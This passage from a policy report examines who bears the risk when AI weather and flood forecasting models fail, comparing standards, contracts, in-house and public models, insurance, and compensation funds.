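The protocol carries little information about the forecast. It labels an event "likely" above a probability of about 50% and "possible" below that, so flood risks of 10% and 45% can get the same label. It has no dedicated field for the model or its version, though an agency can add one as an extra parameter. Recording the version would make it much easier to find every warning that relied on a faulty one.

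The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes three other relevant standards, all voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 22322 gives agencies guidance on organising public warnings, from monitoring hazards to telling people what to do, but sets no accuracy threshold for forecasts.

ISO 9001 covers quality management in any kind of organisation. A certified weather service must define what it needs from outside suppliers, check what it receives, control changes to its own processes and correct failures. These requirements, if applied seriously, would oblige the service to set acceptance criteria for a commercial forecast and review them when the model changes. The service writes those criteria itself, so a weak test can still satisfy the standard.

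ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. Its controls include testing, monitoring and a plan for telling users about incidents, but an organisation can leave out any it can justify as unnecessary. A certificate shows that an auditor has examined how the company manages AI, but it isn't evidence that WeatherNext predicts floods well. A buyer should also check whether the certificate covers the team and product in question.

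### A proposal to test the physics

The most specific proposal for AI models in Earth science is in *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science*, an October 2026 white paper by Kelp, Arzani and colleagues. It is addressed to the US National Academies, which are planning Earth science priorities for 2028 to 2037. Kelp, Arzani and colleagues argue that accuracy scores measure how closely a forecast matches a reference, but not whether the model represents the physical processes behind it. A model could score well by learning that two things usually occur together, then fail when a changing climate means they no longer do.

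Their best example is Microsoft's Aurora, fine-tuned for air pollution. It forecasts individual pollutants well up to five days ahead, but does not preserve the chemical relationship between nitrogen oxides and ozone. In some places it predicts negative concentrations, which are impossible. Researchers who examined GraphCast's internal features found that some respond to tropical cyclones and heavy rain, while others reflect only the model's grid and geography.

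Kelp and colleagues set five priorities for evaluating a model: the choice of training data, the effects of fine-tuning, tests under extreme or unfamiliar conditions, study of its internal workings, and checks of its output against physical laws. To test a model under unfamiliar conditions, a researcher can change one input, such as temperature, and check whether the other variables respond as physics predicts. This can't prove that the model uses the right mechanism, but an implausible response is a clear sign of a problem.

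Kelp and colleagues also recommend open datasets for such tests, a research programme on the safety of these models and a shared reporting standard. Under that standard, a developer would report, for example, how closely its model conserves mass, whether it was accurate in extreme as well as typical conditions, and how the developer prepared the training data. They think this would be easier to introduce now than after the models have spread across agencies and companies.

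Physical tests have a big advantage for a warning authority because they could reveal a problem in a new version within days, whereas counting hits and misses means waiting for 29 floods. But they can't replace a record of accuracy. Forecasters had good reason to use Google's hurricane model before anyone could explain why it worked, and a model could obey every conservation law and still predict the heaviest rain in the wrong valley.

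Access is another obstacle. Kelp and colleagues say that independent physical evaluation requires the model's weights and training details. An agency could run many of these tests on the open WeatherNext 2, but for WeatherNext 3 it would have to rely on Google. The proposed standard also includes a report when a developer releases a model, but it sets no notice period before a change and no duty to report a failure.

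### Where the gaps are

The table compares these rules with five things a warning authority and the public need. "Gap" means the rule contains no clear requirement. The rules are weakest on notice of changes for the authority and on redress for the public. None of the rules provides compensation, so victims still depend on liability law, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

| Rule | Testing | Change notice | Monitoring | Incident reporting | Redress |
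|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMO manual, for designated centres | Standard scores for many forecast types | **Gap:** documentation only after the change | Regular verification | **Gap:** only non-compliance with the manual | **Gap** |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses from December 2027 | Before first use | Partial: changes planned in advance | By provider and deployer | Within 15 days, or 10 after a death | Complaint to a regulator |
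| EU AI Act, ordinary public warnings | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| M-25-21, high-impact federal uses | Before use | **Gap** | By the agency | **Gap** | Human review or appeal |
| M-25-22, federal purchases | Partial: through the contract | Partial: new AI features | Partial: through the contract | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| CAP and ISO 22322 | **Gap** | **Gap** | Partial: the hazard, not the model | Partial: updating or cancelling alerts | **Gap** |
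| ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, if adopted | The organisation's own criteria | Partial: control of its own changes | The organisation's own procedures | Partial: a plan for telling users | **Gap** |
| Reporting standard proposed by Kelp and colleagues | Physical tests | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** |

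## Arrangements that would move the risk

Under a common principle in contract and accident law, a risk should fall on whoever can best control it or, if nobody can, on whoever can best absorb the loss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party who can prevent a loss at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Google's standard terms leave the user with almost every risk, including some that only Google can control. An agency could change this by negotiating a contract, running its own copy of an open model, using a public model, or buying insurance.

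### Control and the ability to pay

A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent:

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of the loss without and with the precaution. Suppose a bad model update has a 2% chance each year of causing a USD 10 million loss in a country, and a test before release would halve that chance. The test is worth 0.01 × 10 million, or USD 100,000 a year, to each country. If it costs USD 300,000, no country would pay for it alone. But if 30 countries use the model, the test is worth USD 3 million a year to them together, and the supplier has to run it only once.

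The supplier is the right party to run this test. But if it owes each of the 30 agencies at most USD 500, a bad update could cost it no more than USD 15,000 in contract claims, so its main reason to spend USD 300,000 on the test would be to protect its reputation.

The principle works less well when a poor country uses a free service. The supplier controls the model and could absorb the loss, while the country can do neither. But the supplier can't add the expected loss, here USD 200,000 a year, to its price, as a company that sells forecasts could. It can only accept the cost or withdraw the service, and the country may be worse off without the forecasts than with the risk.

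The risk from input faults is also difficult to assign. ECMWF has the most control over its analysis, but gives the data away and accepts no liability for errors. If neither ECMWF nor the agency can reasonably pay, someone else has to, such as a donor or an insurer.

### A negotiated contract

An agency with some bargaining power could ask for terms like these:

| Clause | A reasonable demand | Problem it addresses |
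|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The old version stays available for 12 months after a new one starts | A forced switch during the flood season |
| Notice | Three months before any retraining, however minor | Silent updates |
| Parallel run | Both versions for a full flood season, plus past forecasts from the new one | Triggers that no longer fit |
| Logs | The supplier keeps inputs, version numbers and delivery times for five years | Investigations that rest on the supplier's word |
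| Service level | 99% of forecasts on time, counted separately for the flood season | Outages and delays |
| Liability cap | An amount related to plausible losses, for breaches of the other clauses | A supplier that loses nothing by breaking them |

The service level needs careful wording. A model that runs four times a day produces 1,460 forecasts a year, so a 99% target allows 14 late or missing ones. If all 14 fall in the same week, the agency loses half of that week's 28 forecasts, but the supplier still meets its target. The same target measured over a 90-day flood season allows only three late or missing forecasts.

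A fixed version of the model does not guarantee stable forecasts. GraphCast's forecasts got worse with ECMWF's new analysis in May 2026, although nobody had changed the model. The contract should also require the supplier to test the model when an important input changes, and to offer a retrained version if accuracy falls.

These demands would not necessarily cost much. At Google DeepMind's figure of less than a minute per forecast on one chip, running an old version four times a day with 64 ensemble members would take little more than four hours of chip time daily. The staff to maintain it would probably cost more. Google already publishes past forecasts for its river model. *The Next-Generation Google Flood Forecasting Model & Community Resources* (Loike, Nearing and Cohen, 2026) describes the archive, which covers several decades and comes from the current operational model. A flood agency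 can use it to reset its triggers without negotiating anything.

The liability cap is harder to agree on. Suppose the supplier accepts a cap of USD 1 million for each of 30 agencies, and each agency has a 2% chance per year of making a successful claim. The expected cost is USD 600,000 a year, or USD 20,000 per agency, which the supplier could charge as a fee. But one bad update could harm all 30 agencies and cost the supplier USD 30 million. The supplier would probably insist on a limit for all customers together, which would leave each agency with less compensation after such a failure.

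NOAA's research agreement with Google is the most prominent negotiated arrangement, but few weather services can offer a supplier as much as the National Hurricane Center can.

Smaller services could negotiate together. In September 2026 EUMETNET (2026), a network of European weather services, asked companies for ideas on how to collaborate on AI, though the request is non-binding and may not lead to a contract. Competition should also help, because an agency that can credibly switch to another model is in a better position to ask for notice periods. In January 2026 Nvidia announced its Earth-2 family of open weather models, and the company Brightband was among the first to run one operationally, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

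Negotiated contracts help least in the countries that most need protection. A supplier has little reason to accept new obligations to a user who pays nothing, and a poor country may be unable to afford even the USD 20,000 fee. A donor could pay it, perhaps as part of a grant for a warning system.

### Running the model in-house

Google's August 2026 release lets an agency run WeatherNext 2 on its own computers. The repository contains the full model and a smaller one with a grid of about 111 kilometres. The small model runs in a free online notebook, which is useful for training staff, but its grid squares are too large to show which valley will get the rain.

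An agency with its own copy of the model no longer depends on Google's servers, and nobody can change that copy without the agency's knowledge. The agency still depends on ECMWF's analysis. The training data for the released weights end in 2024, according to a Hugging Face page for an adapted version. The agency would therefore have to fine-tune the model itself to suit the analysis ECMWF has produced since its May upgrade.

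It would also take on the work of a forecasting centre. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (Dueben, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements of operational forecasting, including continuity around the clock, monitoring, audit trails and fallback options. Staffing alone is a serious obstacle. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and more like five or six with holidays and illness. Even rich countries find this hard. The news outlet The Logic reports that Environment Canada still has a long way to go, in both technology and staffing, before it can move beyond early experiments with open-source weather models.

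The Czech Hydrometeorological Institute (ČHMÚ) is trying a more limited version of this for floods. In June 2026 Google released the code for training its river model (Nearing and Cohen, 2026, *The next chapter in flood resilience*). ČHMÚ had tested the code beforehand and written an adapter that connects it to Delft-FEWS, a platform many flood agencies use to run their models. Other agencies can use the adapter too.

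Under ČHMÚ's research plan for the year, *Specifikace plnění DKRVO pro rok 2026* (2026), the institute will train the model on its own measurements and on ERA5, starting with rivers whose flow people have altered little. It expects the model to run fully automatically eventually. Meanwhile, the institute is still developing its conventional river models, so it should have something to compare the AI forecasts with.

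The cautious start limits the model's use for warnings. It will forecast flow in daily steps, and a daily average can miss a short flood. If a river carries 100 cubic metres per second for 18 hours and 700 for the other six, its daily average is 250, so even a perfect daily forecast would stay well below a danger level of 500. ČHMÚ is also leaving dammed rivers until later, and many towns lie downstream of dams.

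Local training data can make a big difference. Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, tested Google's current river model at more than 1,200 gauges. They scored it with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − forecast)² / Σ(observed − average)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than always predicting the river's average flow scores 0. Seven days ahead, the median score was 0.64 when the training data included earlier measurements from the same gauge and 0.48 without them. A weather service with its own river records may therefore be able to improve on a model trained without them, but a country without gauges cannot do this even with good software.

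The river model also depends on weather forecasts from outside sources, including GraphCast. When Cohen and colleagues trained it without GraphCast, the seven-day scores fell to 0.50 with local measurements and 0.37 without. ECMWF stopped producing its own GraphCast forecasts in May 2026 and Google withdrew its public ones in July, so an agency that wants the full benefit would have to run GraphCast too, or retrain the river model with forecasts from another source. Google Research describes the code as "not an officially supported Google product", so the agency could not count on help.

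Running the model in-house gives the agency more control, but no one else shares the cost of a mistake. This arrangement suits an agency that already has capable staff and good records.

### Public models and shared testing

A public model can spare the agency the operating work without making it depend on a company. Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues point out in *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (2026) that ECMWF runs AI on its own computers, under intergovernmental agreements and its own quality rules. Its member states fund and govern it, so they can press for longer notice periods. Countries outside Europe generally have no such say, even if they depend on the same forecasts.

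ECMWF is also developing an AI flood model, AIFL. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026, *AIFL*) trained it on a reanalysis and then fine-tuned it on forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based model, because river models often lose accuracy when run on live forecasts instead of past weather. When ECMWF changes the weather model, it can retrain the flood model at the same time. The Czech plan doesn't mention such fine-tuning, so ČHMÚ's model could lose some accuracy when it goes into service.

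Public ownership guarantees neither advance notice of model changes nor the best forecast. NOAA upgraded AIGFS without notice in July 2026, and Cohen and colleagues found Google's river model significantly more accurate than GloFAS, the public European system. They work for Google and did not test AIFL, but an agency can't simply ignore the result. If it gives up the more accurate model to get a more dependable supplier, residents bear the harm from any additional missed floods.

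Countries could set up a regional centre that tests commercial and public models for all of them. If 15 countries each recorded four floods a year, one country alone would need more than seven years to collect the 29 floods needed to confirm a large fall in the hit rate, but together they could do it in about six months. If the centre cost USD 600,000 a year, split equally, each country would pay USD 40,000 a year.

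Some shared testing already exists. WMO's *Forecasting the Future* describes work on a common framework for using AI forecasts, aimed particularly at the poorest countries and small island states. It also describes ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, which evaluates AI forecasts from different developers under the same rules. The Quest's forecasts are for weeks to months ahead, so a flood agency could not use the scores to decide whether to trust a forecast of tomorrow's rainfall.

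A regional centre would have to publish separate results for each country. It would also need early access to new versions of the model, which a supplier could refuse. Unless its members agreed otherwise, it would owe nothing to a country that followed its advice and failed to warn of a flood.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance can cover losses that nobody could have prevented. Before Hurricane Melissa, Jamaica had arranged a catastrophe bond through the World Bank. Its investors would lose their money if a storm's location and central pressure met conditions fixed in advance. Melissa met those conditions, and Jamaica received the full USD 150 million. Jamaica did not have to show that a forecast was wrong or that anyone was at fault. But the payment was about 1.7% of the USD 8.8 billion in damage, and it went to the government, not directly to families.

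An agency could also insure against forecast failures. The policy might pay USD 1 million if a river passes its danger level and the model did not predict this a day earlier. If a town floods once in five years on average and the model misses 20% of floods, the chance of a payment is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4% a year. The expected cost is USD 40,000 a year, and the premium would be higher to cover the insurer's expenses. If the model's hit rate fell from 80% to 60%, the expected cost would double to USD 80,000, so the insurer would have a strong financial reason to ask about every model update.

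Such a policy would give someone a reason to tamper with a gauge, as the bets on temperatures in Paris did. Insurers also rely on losses in different places being largely independent, but a bad update could cause missed floods in every country that uses the model. A poor country might well decide that spending USD 40,000 a year on river gauges would do more good.

A compensation fund could spread the cost more widely. The best precedent is vaccine compensation, which has protected the supply of vaccines without leaving injured people to bear the cost. In the 1980s lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the American market, so Congress set up a programme, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured people without requiring them to prove negligence. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the COVAX vaccine scheme set up a similar programme for 92 poorer countries, financed by a levy on donor-funded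 doses.

Commercial users of forecasts, such as energy companies and traders, could pay into a fund. The World Bank's *Four conditions for AI in weather forecasts to deliver for development* suggests using the economic gains from forecasts to help pay for producing them. Part of the money could go to victims of failed warnings.

Forecasts differ from vaccines in one respect, because a vaccine can injure someone but a forecast does not cause the flood. Suppose two families in different villages lose their homes to flooding on the same night. A model wrongly predicted low water for one village and did not cover the other. A fund for failed forecasts would pay only the first family, which is hard to justify. A fund for everyone who is flooded would be fairer, but it would be ordinary disaster relief. It would also give suppliers no reason to improve their models, unless each supplier's contribution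 rose with the number of floods its model missed.

### Should suppliers share the responsibility?

There is a good case for leaving all responsibility with the warning authority. The WMO says human experts remain responsible for evaluating AI output and turning it into action. Only the authority knows its rivers, sees the other forecasts and decides how much risk justifies a warning. Given a 20% chance of flooding, one agency may evacuate a campsite and another may wait, and the supplier cannot know which is right. An authority that could blame the supplier might also spend less on a fallback.

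Liability could also distort the forecasts. If a supplier had to pay for missed floods but not for false alarms, it would have an incentive to publish 25% when its model calculated 10%. An agency that warns at 20% would then issue a warning it would not have issued on the model's original figure. The published probabilities would lose the calibration that makes them useful, and the agency's forecasters would learn to discount them.

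One argument for making suppliers share responsibility is that even a careful authority cannot tell that a company has retrained a closed model unless the company discloses it or the forecasts visibly change. The companies answer mainly to their shareholders, as Global Geneva notes, and a company that pays nothing for a silent update has little financial reason to prevent one. Larosa and colleagues rated unresolved liability for AI errors at 3 on a severity scale from 1 to 4, and dependence on proprietary models at 3.25. These scores are only their judgments about European climate services, and the four often disagreed. But their concern fits the experience of WeatherNext 2 users, who waited 16 weeks for a version trained on the new analysis.

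The authority should be responsible for the warning, and the supplier for the things that only it controls: announcing changes, labelling versions correctly, delivering on time and disclosing known faults. If the supplier's liability depends on whether it did these things, and not on whether a flood came, the supplier has no reason to inflate its probabilities. Residents would still not be compensated when an honest forecast turned out wrong, so a country that wants to protect them also needs insurance or a compensation fund.

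### Who would bear each fault

The table assumes that the contract contains the clauses listed above and that the public provider, like ECMWF, accepts no liability. An outage means no forecast arrives, and a delivery fault means one arrives late, damaged or under the wrong date. An entry of "Agency" means the agency has no one else to claim from. Residents bear whatever the agency, supplier, insurer or fund does not pay, which may be everything if the agency is immune from lawsuits.

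| Fault | Negotiated contract | Open weights in-house | Public model | Insurance or fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input fault | Agency, unless the supplier failed to test an important change | Agency | Agency | Insurer or fund, up to its limit |
| Model fault | Agency for ordinary errors; supplier for known faults it concealed | Agency, which can also retrain the model | Agency, though the provider pays to fix the model | Insurer or fund, up to its limit |
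| Silent update | Supplier, up to the cap | Cannot happen to the model; agency if an input changes | Agency, with some protection from notice rules | Insurer or fund, which may try to recover the money from the supplier |
| Outage | Supplier, up to the cap, if it misses the service level | Agency | Agency | Insurer or fund, if a missing forecast counts as a miss |
| Delivery fault | Supplier until the file reaches the agency; agency afterwards | Agency | Agency | Insurer or fund, if the policy or rules cover late and faulty files |
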